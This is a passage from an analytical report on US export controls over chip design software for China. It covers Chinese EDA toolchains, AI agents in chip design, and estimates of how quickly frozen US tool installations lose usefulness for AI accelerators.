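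Empyrean has been on the US Entity List since December 2024, so it can't lawfully buy the US tools that would be the obvious benchmark for its own. Reinsch and Junusova report that Empyrean responded to the listing by transferring control to the state-owned China Electronics Corporation.

### The toolchain from Huawei and Phlexing

On November 24, 2026, Phlexing's chairman, He Qing, presented 韬EDA (Tao EDA), a toolchain that Huawei and Phlexing had built together and tested on a real chip project. Its name comes from the Chinese term for Huawei's Tau proposal. According to TechNode, He Qing called it the industry's first successful integration of a Chinese toolchain. If that is right, nobody had connected Chinese tools this way on a real project before, although vendors had been announcing 7 nm support for years.

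Connecting the tools is difficult, even with standard file formats. Suppose the router estimates that a wire adds 20 picoseconds of delay, but the delay calculated from the extraction tool's values is 26. If thousands of paths have similar mismatches, the router will keep making changes that the timing check rejects. The developers have to compare the tools on the same design, find out why their results differ and adjust one of them. US vendors have done this for decades, and they sell routers and signoff tools that share much of their code.

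Huawei and Phlexing also began jointly developing a process design kit in 2024, according to 凤凰网科技's *国产芯片设计软件不再“各干各的”？* (2026). The kit is meant to work across different manufacturing processes, sizes and chip structures. An ordinary kit covers one process, but a stacked chip may combine two. A wire in the upper layer can affect a transistor in the lower one, and neither foundry's kit covers both layers.

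This work is the closest known Chinese equivalent to the early cooperation between TSMC and its software vendors. In 2019, Chinese vendors often got access to a process only after the foundry had finished developing it, and the access was sometimes incomplete, according to TechNode (2019). Their tools were late for every new node as a result, even if their programmers were good. Huawei has now brought chip designers, foundries and packaging companies together on one project. If the foundries keep sharing their data early, Chinese vendors could supply node-matched releases for Chinese processes, which old US tools can't provide on their own.

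The partners have also published a count of new functions:

| Year | New functions | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 27 | 27 |
| 2026 | 37 | 64 |
| 2027 (planned) | 30 | 94 |

The numbers suggest steady work, but a "function" could be anything from a new report format to a new method for calculating capacitance. Customers would learn more from a comparison of GloryEX's results with measurements of finished chips.

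In the TechNode and 凤凰网科技 reports, He Qing also didn't name the chip, its process node or its foundry. The reports didn't mention a tape-out or name the other Chinese tools in the chain either. The chip could have been a 7 nm accelerator or a much simpler 28 nm design. The test is therefore good evidence that a Chinese flow can run from one tool to the next, but weak evidence that it can replace US tools for an Ascend accelerator.

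Even two good Chinese tools would help a company with a frozen installation. Extraction and power analysis depend heavily on the foundry's latest data, so old tools for these steps lose their value early. HiSilicon could keep its old router and use GloryEX to calculate the wires' resistance and capacitance with current data from SMIC.

### Whether a decade is the right estimate

Reinsch and Junusova wrote in October 2025 that experts consider China unlikely to develop leading design tools for at least another decade. They expected Chinese alternatives for specific steps sooner, but not for the whole design process or for the most advanced manufacturing. They quote Empyrean as saying that replacing Synopsys and Cadence is "like coming to carmakers and asking to build rockets."

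The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published the paper with funding from companies and groups including SEMI ESDA, the design software industry's association. Vendors who want to keep selling to China benefit from the argument that export controls create dangerous competitors. The paper's estimate that those competitors are a decade behind does little to support that argument, so the funding is not a strong reason to distrust the estimate.

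The figures behind the estimate also show a wide gap in research spending and staff. According to Reinsch and Junusova, the global industry spends $4.6 billion a year on research and employs 43,000 people, while Chinese companies spend $270 million and employ 4,500. The $4.6 billion figure must be old or narrowly defined, since Synopsys alone now spends $2.48 billion, though partly on other products. Chinese vendors' share of their home market rose from 6.2% in 2018 to 11.5% in 2020, then grew more slowly to 12.5% in 2022.

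But the estimate is about leading tools, and many Chinese companies don't need those. SMIC's customers need tools that are good enough for a 7 nm-class process, which US vendors already supported in 2018. A weaker tool can also still produce a usable chip. In the earlier multiplier example, wires accounted for 200 of the path's 465 picoseconds, and the setup time was 30. Suppose a Chinese router makes the wires 10% longer and their delay grows in proportion:

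US router: 1 ÷ (465 + 30) ps = 2.02 GHz

Chinese router: 1 ÷ (485 + 30) ps = 1.94 GHz

The chip is 4% slower. A phone company competing with Apple might not accept many such slowdowns, but a Chinese cloud company that can't buy Nvidia's best accelerators probably would. Signoff tools have less room for error, because a wrong result can ruin the chip.

A decade is therefore a plausible estimate for developing tools that compete with Synopsys at TSMC's newest node. A complete Chinese flow at 7 nm would probably take less time, because Chinese developers already have products for most of the steps and a large customer in Huawei. AI could speed up both.

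### Using AI agents in place of the vendor

An AI agent can operate a design tool much as an engineer does, by writing a script, running the program, reading the log and trying again. 吴 (2026) reported in *WAIC 2026 的 “隐形主角”* that visitors to a Shanghai conference in July could see the Chinese formal checking tool HimaFormal MC working with an agent called UCAgent. Formal checking suits agents well because its results are clear-cut, so the agent can tell whether it has succeeded.

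Xpeedic has introduced an agent platform called AgentEvo. It also worked with the computer maker Lenovo to build an agent for circuit boards that makes building component libraries 50% more efficient, according to 快科技's *唯一国产EDA落地案例亮相DAC！芯和联手联想发布AI Agent* (2026). Building a library is routine work with clear right answers, so the same gain is less certain for routing an accelerator.

For a frozen installation, the most direct benefit is faster workarounds. The middle case in the earlier estimate for bug fixes assumed four blocking bugs, three weeks to work around each one alone and one week with the vendor's help. Respins added about half a week. Suppose agents halve the time the team needs on its own:

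4 × (1.5 − 1) + 0.5 = 2.5 weeks

The expected delay falls from 8.5 weeks to 2.5. But vendors use agents too. If they halve their own response time to half a week, losing their help costs the team more again:

4 × (1.5 − 0.5) + 0.5 = 4.5 weeks

Agents can't easily repair the old program, because vendors ship it without the source code. But they can write a script that avoids the bug, or a separate program to replace the step that fails. Free tools such as Yosys are easier to repair, since anyone can read and change their code.

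Chinese vendors, who own their source code, may gain more from agents than their customers do. An agent can write new features, generate tests and look for the cause of a crash, which makes a small workforce less of a handicap. Vendors could also check their tools against old US ones, for example by running the same layout through a new Chinese extraction tool and an old American one and having an agent investigate every difference. US vendors' licenses typically forbid using their software to develop a competing product, but that restriction is hard to enforce from abroad.

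However, vendors supply more than code. An agent might write a good extraction program quickly, but somebody still has to manufacture and measure test structures to find out how a new SMIC process behaves. As agents do more of the programming, a vendor's position depends more on foundry data and on customers' willingness to risk a tape-out.

### Agents that depend on a service

US vendors are building agents too, and some may be easier to cut off than ordinary software. In February 2026, Cadence introduced its ChipStack AI Super Agent, a service that helps engineers design, debug, verify and sign off chips, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cadence Touts AI as Way to Speed Design, Cope With Labor Crunch* (2026). In June, Synopsys chief executive Sassine Ghazi discussed charging for agents through a subscription plus tokens, the units of text that AI models process, according to Liu's *Synopsys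 CEO eyes subscription-plus-token model in AI Agentic era* (2026).

If such an agent runs on the vendor's servers, a cutoff leaves the customer without a copy of it. The router and the timing tool would still work, but the team would have to do the agent's work by hand or adapt another agent. The longer a team has relied on the agent, the fewer of its engineers will remember how to set up the tools without it.

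Synopsys (2026) announced on September 30 that it had signed a multi-year agreement with OpenAI to develop GPT-Synopsys, which will link its tools much more closely to an AI model. Engineers will be able to give GPT-Synopsys agents a design goal. The agents will then run Synopsys's tools, interpret the results, make changes and repeat until they have a verified result for the engineers to review, according to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 同新思达成合作，共同开发 GPT-Synopsys 芯片设计模型*. OpenAI gets a license for the tools, and the two companies share the revenue.

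On October 9, the Chinese outlet IT之家 reported in *新思科技拟寻求与中国AI实验室合作，在华加速芯片设计* (2026) that Synopsys might offer something similar with Chinese AI models. The report was based on an interview that Ravi Subramanian, Synopsys's chief product management officer, gave to Nikkei Asia. It opens by describing a plan to work with Chinese model developers, but by its own account Subramanian said only that Synopsys had begun exploring partnerships with Chinese AI labs so that it could tailor similar tools to the Chinese market. The idea is still at an early stage, and IT之家 gave no partner, product or date.

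The idea makes commercial sense because OpenAI doesn't offer its models in mainland China and Synopsys wants to stop losing customers there. Synopsys faces geopolitical and competitive pressure in the country, according to DIGITIMES's *Synopsys confronts a split China market as it pivots to next-gen IP*.

A partnership could raise or lower US leverage. Chinese customers who use the agents would depend more on current Synopsys software and so lose more in a cutoff. But a Chinese lab that trains a model to operate Synopsys's tools would still have the model after a cutoff. The model could help customers run their frozen installations, and with some retraining it might learn to operate Chinese tools as well. Much would depend on whether Synopsys let the lab keep the model or ran it on servers Synopsys controlled.

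### Customers and research money

Critics of the controls argue that cutting off updates gives Chinese vendors the customers they need to improve and deprives US vendors of money they would have spent on research.

The argument about customers rests on how design tools mature. Randall writes in TechNode that a new tool is full of bugs when customers first try it and that developers can't find them all in a lab. Suppose each project has a 1% chance of running into a particular bug. The chance that at least one customer finds it is:

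chance of finding the bug = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

where n is the number of projects. With 20 projects the chance is 18%, and with 100 it is 63%. A ban that pushes 80 more projects onto a Chinese tool could therefore help its developers more than a government grant would.

The loss for US vendors is easier to estimate. Reinsch and Junusova put the Chinese market at $1.69 billion in 2023, with about 80% going to the big three. If all three spent 35% of their revenue on research, as Synopsys does, and cut it in proportion to their sales, losing the whole market would reduce their research by:

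1.69 × 0.80 × 0.35 = $0.47 billion a year

That is about a tenth of the $4.6 billion that Reinsch and Junusova give for the global industry. An AI-generated summary on Caixin Global puts the Chinese market at $3.75 billion, which would raise the loss to about $1.05 billion. The actual figure may lie between the two, since Cadence alone earned almost $500 million in China in the first nine months of 2025.

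US vendors could probably absorb the smaller loss. Synopsys expects revenue to grow 15% in its 2027 financial year, to $11.15 billion. That increase of about $1.45 billion is slightly more than all three vendors' sales in China by the lower estimate. The same money would matter far more to Chinese vendors. Their 12.5% share of a $1.69 billion market is worth $211 million, so winning half of the big three's Chinese sales would roughly quadruple their revenue.

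Sales figures so far don't show a rapid shift to Chinese tools. Empyrean's revenue in the first half of 2026 was only 13% higher than a year earlier, although The Wire China reported that the 2025 ban had helped Chinese developers. Cadence's sales in China in the third quarter of 2025, just after the ban, were larger than Empyrean's for the whole year. Customers may still be testing Chinese tools or buying them from Empyrean's rivals, but many seem to have returned to their US vendors as soon as they could.

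Frozen installations may also slow the switch to Chinese tools. A company that can still run its old copy of a US router has less reason to pay for a weaker Chinese one, and pirated copies have the same effect. Reinsch and Junusova note that piracy especially hurts small Chinese vendors, because they depend on their home market. A ban on updates that leaves old copies running therefore helps Chinese vendors less than one that disables them, at least until those copies can no longer do the job.

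Supporters of the controls reply that China was going to replace US software anyway. Its government began supporting chip design tools in the 1990s, when Project 909 gave 100 million yuan to seven design firms, including Empyrean. According to CSIS, China set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and made self-sufficiency in chips a priority of its Made in China 2025 plan in 2015. The five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 listed design software among the areas that needed a breakthrough, and the government wanted Chinese vendors to hold 22% of the home market by 2025. The vendors probably missed that target, since Randall still put the big three's share at around 80% that year.

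The policy came before the controls, but the controls may still have made a difference. CSIS also says that semiconductor self-sufficiency rose further on the national agenda after 2018, when the United States restricted the telecom company ZTE and then Huawei. The government had found it easier to pay developers than to persuade chip designers to use the developers' products. A design team with current Synopsys tools had little reason to risk a tape-out on an unproven router, whatever the five-year plan called for. Huawei did have a reason after 2019, and it is now the customer behind the most ambitious Chinese toolchain.

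Wessner (2026) argues in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that controls can delay China's progress but can't secure lasting US leadership, and that the United States should combine targeted restrictions with sustained investment in its own research. Public money could replace half a billion dollars a year in research spending, but it couldn't recover the customers and bug reports that Chinese vendors would gain from a long ban.

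## How fast a frozen installation loses usefulness for AI accelerators

Since 2020, analysts have disagreed about how long a company can keep designing good chips after US vendors stop supplying it. Their forecasts use phrases such as "medium term" and don't give a yearly rate of decline. Some forecasts are about expiring licenses, while others are about the lack of a Chinese replacement.

### What analysts have predicted

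The bleakest forecast is in Fuller's *Cutting Off Our Nose to Spite Our Face* (2020), a paper for a Johns Hopkins University laboratory. Fuller expected that Huawei would be unable to design chips effectively once its contracts with the three big vendors ran out, and that Chinese suppliers were very unlikely to fill the gap within five years. The evidence included anonymous interviews with people in the industry. But Fuller assumed that Huawei would have no access to the tools, so the forecast doesn't apply to a company that can still run its old copies.

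The consultancy Compass Lexecon (2020) came to the opposite conclusion. It studied foreign tools and possible workarounds and found that Chinese customers had "ample" solutions in the short, medium and long term. Cadence commissioned the study, according to Kleinhans (2022) in *The EDA Chokepoint Dilemma?*, and had an obvious interest in showing that stricter controls would fail.

Kleinhans took a position between the two, arguing that the United States and its allies can use design software to hold back Chinese chip design in the medium term. Kleinhans predicted that no Chinese company would cover the whole design process before 2030, but expected Chinese alternatives for particular steps much sooner. These predictions are based on market structure, including high research costs and the vendors' close work with foundries, and not on tests of old software.

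In 2025, Stewart Randall wrote in TechNode that the harm would depend on when each company's contract ended. Companies with little time left could face delays, while others could plan for alternatives. Tom's Hardware expected the ban to hurt China's most advanced chips in the short term and to strengthen Chinese competitors in the long term.

The closest thing to a measurement came after Huawei launched its 7 nm-class phone chip in 2023. CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* judged the design at least equal to the best Western phone chips of the 7 nm era and saw no significant erosion in the quality of HiSilicon's work. By contrast, Dan Hutcheson of the chip analysis firm TechInsights, discussing the same chip in a webinar that DIGITIMES Asia covered, said the controls had stopped Huawei "pretty cold" and guessed that it had since made major progress on its own tools.

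None of these forecasts isolates the effect of missing updates. This report's own estimate, below, uses foundries' dates and figures where they exist and assumptions elsewhere.

### Falling behind by whole nodes

A frozen installation becomes less useful in two ways. The range of nodes it can handle stays fixed, so it falls further behind each time foundries introduce a newer one. The team using it also gradually becomes slower than one with current tools, even at the nodes it can still handle.

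Suppose that a new node arrives every C years and improves energy efficiency by a factor g. A chip made n nodes behind the newest one then has this share of the leading efficiency:

relative efficiency = 1 ÷ gⁿ

With C = 2.5 years and g = 1.3, an installation is two nodes behind after five years:

n = 5 ÷ 2.5 = 2

1 ÷ 1.3² = 59%

TSMC's schedule suggests a slightly longer interval between full nodes. Its 3 nm process entered volume production at the end of 2022, and A14 should follow in the second half of 2028. That is two full nodes (2 nm and A14) in 5.5 to 6 years, or one every 2.75 to 3 years. The count excludes A16, which adds backside power at about the same gate density as N2P, and A13, which works with A14's design flow. The estimate uses 2.75 years.

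For the efficiency gain, TSMC promises that A14 will use 23% less power than N2P at the same speed:

g = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.23) = 1.30

The original value of g therefore still fits for logic circuits. But an accelerator also uses a lot of power to move data to and from memory, and a new node helps less with that. A plausible range for g is 1.2 to 1.4.

The timing of the cutoff matters because nodes arrive in steps. The years in the table run from the cutoff to the start of a new project, because the team chooses its node then.

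| When the cutoff comes | Tools for the next two nodes appear after | Nodes behind after 1, 3 and 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Just before a new node's tools | 0 and 2.75 years | 1, 2, 2 |
| Halfway between two nodes | 1.4 and 4.1 years | 0, 1, 2 |
| Just after a new node's tools | 2.75 and 5.5 years | 0, 1, 1 |

A company with full A14 tools that lost its updates today would be in the last row, since two vendors completed their certification only in November. It could match its competitors' choice of node until about mid-2029.

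That assumes its tools can read every later version of the A14 design kit. If foundries revise their kits about once a month, as Richardson and Aarne estimate, a two-year project would see 24 revisions. Suppose each has a 1% chance of requiring a newer tool. The chance of getting through the project without a problem is:

0.99²⁴ = 79%

If the risk is 5% per revision, the chance falls to 29%. But at the pace of SkyWater's later releases, a two-year project would see only about three revisions, and the chance at the same 5% risk would be 86%. A team that fails this test has to use an older node whose kit is stable, which puts it one node behind from the start, as in the first row.

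### Getting slower at the nodes that remain

The earlier estimate for bug fixes gave an expected delay of 8.5 weeks for a two-year project in the middle case. It assumed that a respin takes 26 weeks, which is at the lower end for advanced chips. Kundojjala and colleagues put the delay from a respin at 6 to 12 months and its cost at $50 million to $100 million. If a respin took a year, the expected delay would rise by only half a week, because the assumed risk of an extra respin is 2%.

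This delay grows slowly if the team keeps designing the same kind of chip. Going by the earlier comparison of old and new Vivado versions, suppose that a team with updates sees its blocking bugs fall from 4 to 2.7 over three years, at a cost of one week each. The frozen team still has 4, at three weeks each:

at the cutoff: 12 − 4 = 8 weeks lost

three years later: 12 − 2.7 = 9.3 weeks lost

Missing bug fixes therefore add less than half a week of delay per year. Changes in the chips add more, because designers who move to a new type of memory or a larger package have to write scripts for features that other teams get from the vendor. Nobody has published figures for this, so the yearly increase in the estimate is an assumption.

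If d is the starting delay in weeks, s the increase per year and t the number of years since the cutoff, a frozen team finishes this share of the projects that it could finish with updates:

relative productivity = 104 ÷ (104 + d + s × t)

The 104 weeks stand for a two-year project. With d = 8.5 and s = 3, the result after three years is 104 ÷ 121.5, or 86%.

### Three designers, one to five years on

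The effect of a cutoff depends heavily on which foundry the company uses, so the estimate covers three cases:

- **Outside foundry:** The company designs for TSMC's newest nodes and competes with companies that have current tools.
- **SMIC with old US tools:** SMIC writes its kit for old software, and designers accept wider safety margins.
- **SMIC with some Chinese tools:** The company keeps its old US router and buys Chinese tools for steps such as extraction and power analysis. Connecting them costs time at first and saves time later.

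Kleinhans counts more than 40 steps in the chip design process and notes that companies regularly combine tools from several vendors.

Each cell in the next table gives the inputs for a low, a central and a high result, in that order. The low results for SMIC allow for the chance that within five years it adopts a structure that an old router can't handle.

| Input | Outside foundry | SMIC, old US tools | SMIC, some Chinese tools |
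|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes behind after 1, 3 and 5 years | (1, 2, 2) / (0, 1, 2) / (0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 1) / none / none | (0, 0, 1) / none / none |
| Efficiency gain per node (g) | 1.4 / 1.3 / 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Efficiency lost to wider margins per year | None | 2% / 1% / 0% | 1% / 0.5% / 0% |
| Starting delay in weeks (d) | 33.3 / 8.5 / 1.1 | 33.3 / 8.5 / 1.1 | 45 / 14.5 / 4 |
| Change in delay per year in weeks (s) | +6 / +3 / +1 | +3 / +1 / 0 | 0 / −2 / −0.5 |

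Multiplying efficiency by productivity gives a rough index of remaining usefulness. It treats a chip with half the efficiency as half a chip. For the outside-foundry case after five years, the central result is:

(1 ÷ 1.3²) × 104 ÷ (104 + 8.5 + 3 × 5) = 0.59 × 0.82 = 48%

For SMIC with old US tools, the efficiency term contains only the wider margins:

(1 − 0.01 × 5) × 104 ÷ (104 + 8.5 + 1 × 5) = 0.95 × 0.89 = 84%

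| Remaining usefulness for new projects (low to high) | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside foundry | 90% (52–98%) | 66% (34–80%) | 48% (32–79%) |
| SMIC, old US tools | 91% (73–99%) | 87% (67–99%) | 84% (47–99%) |
| SMIC, some Chinese tools | 89% (69–97%) | 91% (68–98%) | 93% (51–99%) |

An installation loses about half its usefulness in five years if its owner has to follow TSMC, but only about a sixth if the owner designs for SMIC. An owner that uses Chinese tools at some steps starts slightly worse off and then recovers. That recovery depends on Chinese vendors continuing to improve, which is more likely now than when Fuller made the five-year forecast. Fuller counted about 300 tool developers at Chinese vendors in 2020, and Empyrean's research and development team alone is now almost four times that size.

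The percentages compare each company with itself, at the same foundry and with full updates. They don't mean that a chip from SMIC is nearly as good as one from TSMC. SMIC's 7 nm-class process is three nodes behind TSMC's 2 nm process, which by the same formula leaves it with 46% of the efficiency:

1 ÷ 1.3³ = 46%

Moving from TSMC to SMIC therefore costs a designer more efficiency at once than five years of missed nodes would cost at TSMC.

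Few Chinese accelerator designers are in the outside-foundry case today, because the November 2026 rule makes it harder for foundries to accept their chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in the rule that the change gives the US government "critical oversight" of companies that seek advanced production in third countries. The first row of results applies better to designers of phone processors and to accelerator designers whom the US government approves.

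### Which inputs matter most

The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time while the others stay at their central values. All results are for projects that start five years after the cutoff.

| Input changed | Outside foundry (central result 48%) | SMIC, old US tools (central result 84%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes behind | 48–63% | 65–84% |
| Efficiency gain per node | 42–57% | No effect while no node is missing |
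| Starting delay | 40–51% | 69–90% |
| Yearly growth in delay | 43–52% | 77–88% |
| Wider safety margins | No effect | 80–89% |

For a company that uses an outside foundry, the loss of usefulness depends mostly on how many nodes it misses and the gain from each. For a company that uses SMIC, it depends mainly on how well the company's engineers cope with bugs and whether SMIC introduces something the old tools can't handle. Both would make a difference of about 20 percentage points. SMIC has some control over when it makes such a change, so its customers may get years of warning.

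If AI agents halve the time to a workaround for both the frozen team and the vendor, the starting delay falls to 4.5 weeks, as calculated earlier. That would change the five-year results only slightly, from 48% to 50% for the outside-foundry designer and from 84% to 87% for the SMIC designer. Agents would have a much bigger effect if they could write the features a new node requires, but TSMC would still have to share its data and accept the results at signoff.

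### Chips already in design

Projects that are under way when the updates stop can usually still finish, so buyers of the chips notice the cutoff late. If a project takes two years, a chip that enters production three years after the cutoff comes from a project that began after one year. Its efficiency therefore depends on the node the team could use then:

| Years from the cutoff to production | Start of the project | Central efficiency at an outside foundry |
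|---|---|---|
| 1 | One year before the cutoff | 100% |
| 3 | One year after | 100% |
| 5 | Three years after | 77% |
| 7 | Five years after | 59% |

This two-year lag is largely the same period as the two years between tool certification and volume production, seen from the designer's side rather than the foundry's. Adding the two together would overstate how long a frozen installation stays useful.

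A project that is half finished at the cutoff also loses less time. If blocking bugs are spread evenly over the work, its expected delay is about four weeks instead of eight and a half. Late kit revisions are a bigger danger at that stage.

If AI shortens chip design, the lag will shrink too. With one-year projects, chips from a missed node would reach the market a year earlier. Weeks lost to delays would also take up a larger share of each project unless AI agents reduced them in proportion to the rest of the work.

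### Withholding only some updates

A government could also stop just one kind of delivery. To compare the options, the next estimate uses the central inputs with these changes:

- **Bug fixes only:** The vendor's engineers still help, so a workaround takes 1.5 weeks instead of one. The starting delay is 4 × (1.5 − 1) + 0.5 = 2.5 weeks and doesn't grow.
- **Support only:** The team still gets fixes and lists of known bugs, so it needs 2.5 weeks per workaround instead of three. The starting delay is 4 × (2.5 − 1) = 6 weeks and grows by a week per year.
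- **New-node releases only:** There is no delay, but the designer at the outside foundry misses nodes and the designer at SMIC has to work with wider margins.

| What vendors withhold | Outside foundry after 1, 3 and 5 years | SMIC with old US tools after 1, 3 and 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes only | 98%, 98%, 98% | 98%, 98%, 98% |
| Support only | 94%, 92%, 90% | 94%, 92%, 90% |
| New-node releases only | 100%, 77%, 59% | 99%, 97%, 95% |
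| Everything | 90%, 66%, 48% | 91%, 87%, 84% |

At an outside foundry, losing vendor support does more harm than losing new-node releases in the first year, but after three years the missing releases account for most of the loss. At SMIC, support remains the most important of the three throughout, slightly ahead of updates and new-node releases. The 2022 US restriction on gate-all-around software cut off only new-node features, so by this estimate it should have had almost no effect on companies that design for SMIC.

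Losing both fixes and support is worse than it appears from their separate rows, because each can partly make up for the loss of the other. A vendor engineer who can't offer a patch may know a workaround, and a design team without support may find its problem fixed in the next release.

Vendors would also find it hard to separate fixes from new releases. Keysight, a smaller supplier of chip design software, fixes defects as standard only in its current major release and advises customers to move to the newest version as soon as practical. A customer who couldn't get new releases would soon lose the fixes as well. Synopsys issues major releases of most products every March, June, September and December, with service packs in between. If it followed the same policy, a customer's version could fall out of standard support within three months. After five years without new releases, the customer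 would have missed 20 major ones.

Keysight typically takes up to two weeks just to decide whether and when to fix a reported bug. For most blocking bugs, the vendor's quickest help is therefore a workaround, so the estimate gives more weight to support than to fixes.

The all-China cutoff of 2025 withheld everything, but it was too short to test these numbers.

### When the license runs out first

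The estimate assumes the company can keep running its software. A company that respects its license terms may have to stop long before the tools become obsolete. Synopsys, for example, reportedly issues a new license key every year. An industry source told Fuller in December 2019 that the Commerce Department had rejected every vendor application to keep supplying Huawei.

The table shows the share of customers who could still lawfully use their tools if BIS refused every renewal, assuming the start dates of the one-year keys and three-year contracts are spread evenly.

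| License | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year keys | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Three-year contract with a single key | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| Ten-year license signed just before the cutoff | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With one-year license keys, the average customer would have six months left on its key when renewals stopped. After a year, its tools would still be about 90% as useful as current ones, but it would no longer have the right to run them. The vendor has to keep supplying keys, as it does updates, but losing a key stops the work at once. For a company like Xiaomi, which sells phones abroad and depends on TSMC, losing the key would probably be a bigger problem than losing updates.

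### Checking the estimate against Huawei

Huawei is the only large designer with a long enough record for comparison. It lost its updates in May 2019, just after TSMC's 5 nm tools became available, which is the best case in the timing table. For that case, the estimate is no missed node and a delay of a few weeks for a chip already in development. Huawei's 5 nm phone processor launched with no visible delay, which matches the estimate.

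The SMIC case also fits. If HiSilicon began designing its 2023 phone chip in 2021, about two years after the cutoff, the central inputs for SMIC imply that old US tools would have kept 89% of their usefulness. CSIS judged that the quality of the design had not slipped. That is consistent with an 11% loss, which would be hard to detect in a finished chip, but equally consistent with no loss, so the chip shows only that any decline wasn't dramatic.

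Even that depends on HiSilicon having used old software. Industry officials told CSIS that the company had most likely designed the chip with pirated US tools, and pirated copies could have been newer than 2019. Eric Chen, an analyst at DIGITIMES Research, told DIGITIMES Asia that Huawei could have upgraded its previous processor instead of starting again. Reusing most of a finished design would have required much less of the tools.

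The estimate models only missing updates and doesn't include the loss of a foundry, so it also fails to explain two of Huawei's setbacks. It predicts delays of weeks, but 34 months passed between Huawei's flagship processors. It also doesn't account for the 28.5% fall in Huawei's revenue from 2020 to 2021, which CSIS attributes to the May and August 2020 controls that cut off the company's chip supply.

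The estimate also leaves out progress that doesn't need a new node. By 2026, Huawei's tools from 2019 would have been seven years old, and they were not built for stacked logic. With the low inputs for SMIC, the estimate would then give a delay of more than 50 weeks per project. Huawei still launched a phone chip with two stacked layers, with the help of preliminary tools it had written itself. TechInsights' *Huawei’s Strategic Assault on Moore’s Law* (2026) points out that engineers have had such ideas for five decades, but that cost and heat have limited their use. For a company with Huawei's resources, the estimate probably overstates the delay once the tools are more than about five years old.

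All this evidence comes from phone chips. Accelerators are larger, use much more power and depend on stacked memory, so the same team might lose more time on them.

### How much of an accelerator's progress comes from the node

New nodes account for only part of the improvement in AI chips. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, collected data on 102 Nvidia chips for data centers, from the mid-2000s to 2025. They then fitted growth rates to the best chip of each year:

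| Measure | Growth per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Speed in 16-bit arithmetic | 68.7% | 13.7 times |
| 16-bit speed per watt | 55.4% | 9.1 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 29.6% | 3.7 times |
| Power consumption | 8.6% | 1.5 times |
| Launch price | 22.7% | 2.8 times |

By comparison, a node that improves efficiency by 1.3 times every 2.75 years adds about 10% a year, or 1.6 times over five years. If Nvidia kept up its past pace, the remaining improvement in speed per watt would have to come from elsewhere:

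9.1 ÷ 1.6 = 5.7 times

This comparison understates how much nodes contributed in the past, because new nodes arrived more often and brought bigger gains early in the period. If new nodes had improved efficiency by a factor of 1.5 every two years, they would account for a little under half of the growth on a logarithmic scale. The speeds are also theoretical maximums, which real programs rarely reach.

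Much of the rest came from better circuits. In 2017, Nvidia introduced Tensor Cores, units that multiply two small matrices and add a third in one operation. The first version did 64 multiplications and additions per clock tick. These units, together with the direct support for 16-bit numbers that Nvidia had added a year earlier, raised 16-bit speed roughly tenfold. Designers can also use shorter numbers. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed, where the calculation can tolerate the lower precision.

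A team with a frozen installation can make both kinds of improvement, because the early design and simulation don't depend on the foundry. Its chip will still be less efficient than one from a competitor with the same ideas and a newer node, but better ideas can make up for a missed node or two. Even with chips 59% as efficient as the leading ones, a data center could do the same work by using 1.7 times as much electricity.

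Memory is a more serious problem. If the leading chips' bandwidth keeps growing by 29.6% a year, a chip with today's memory connections will have only 27% of it after five years:

1 ÷ 1.296⁵ = 27%

That gap is much bigger than the 59% for missed nodes, and it matters a lot because AI models constantly read large amounts of data from memory. To keep up, a company needs the new memory, new licensed interface blocks, and software for larger packages. It could instead place more stacks of older memory around the chip, but only until it ran out of room at the edges.

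Chinese accelerators can find buyers at home without matching Nvidia's best chip, though, because they compete with the chips that Nvidia may sell in China. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that proposed changes to US rules could narrow the performance gap between the best restricted and unrestricted chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. If the United States relaxed its chip controls in this way, a Chinese company with old design tools would face much stronger competition at home, even if its own chips got no worse.
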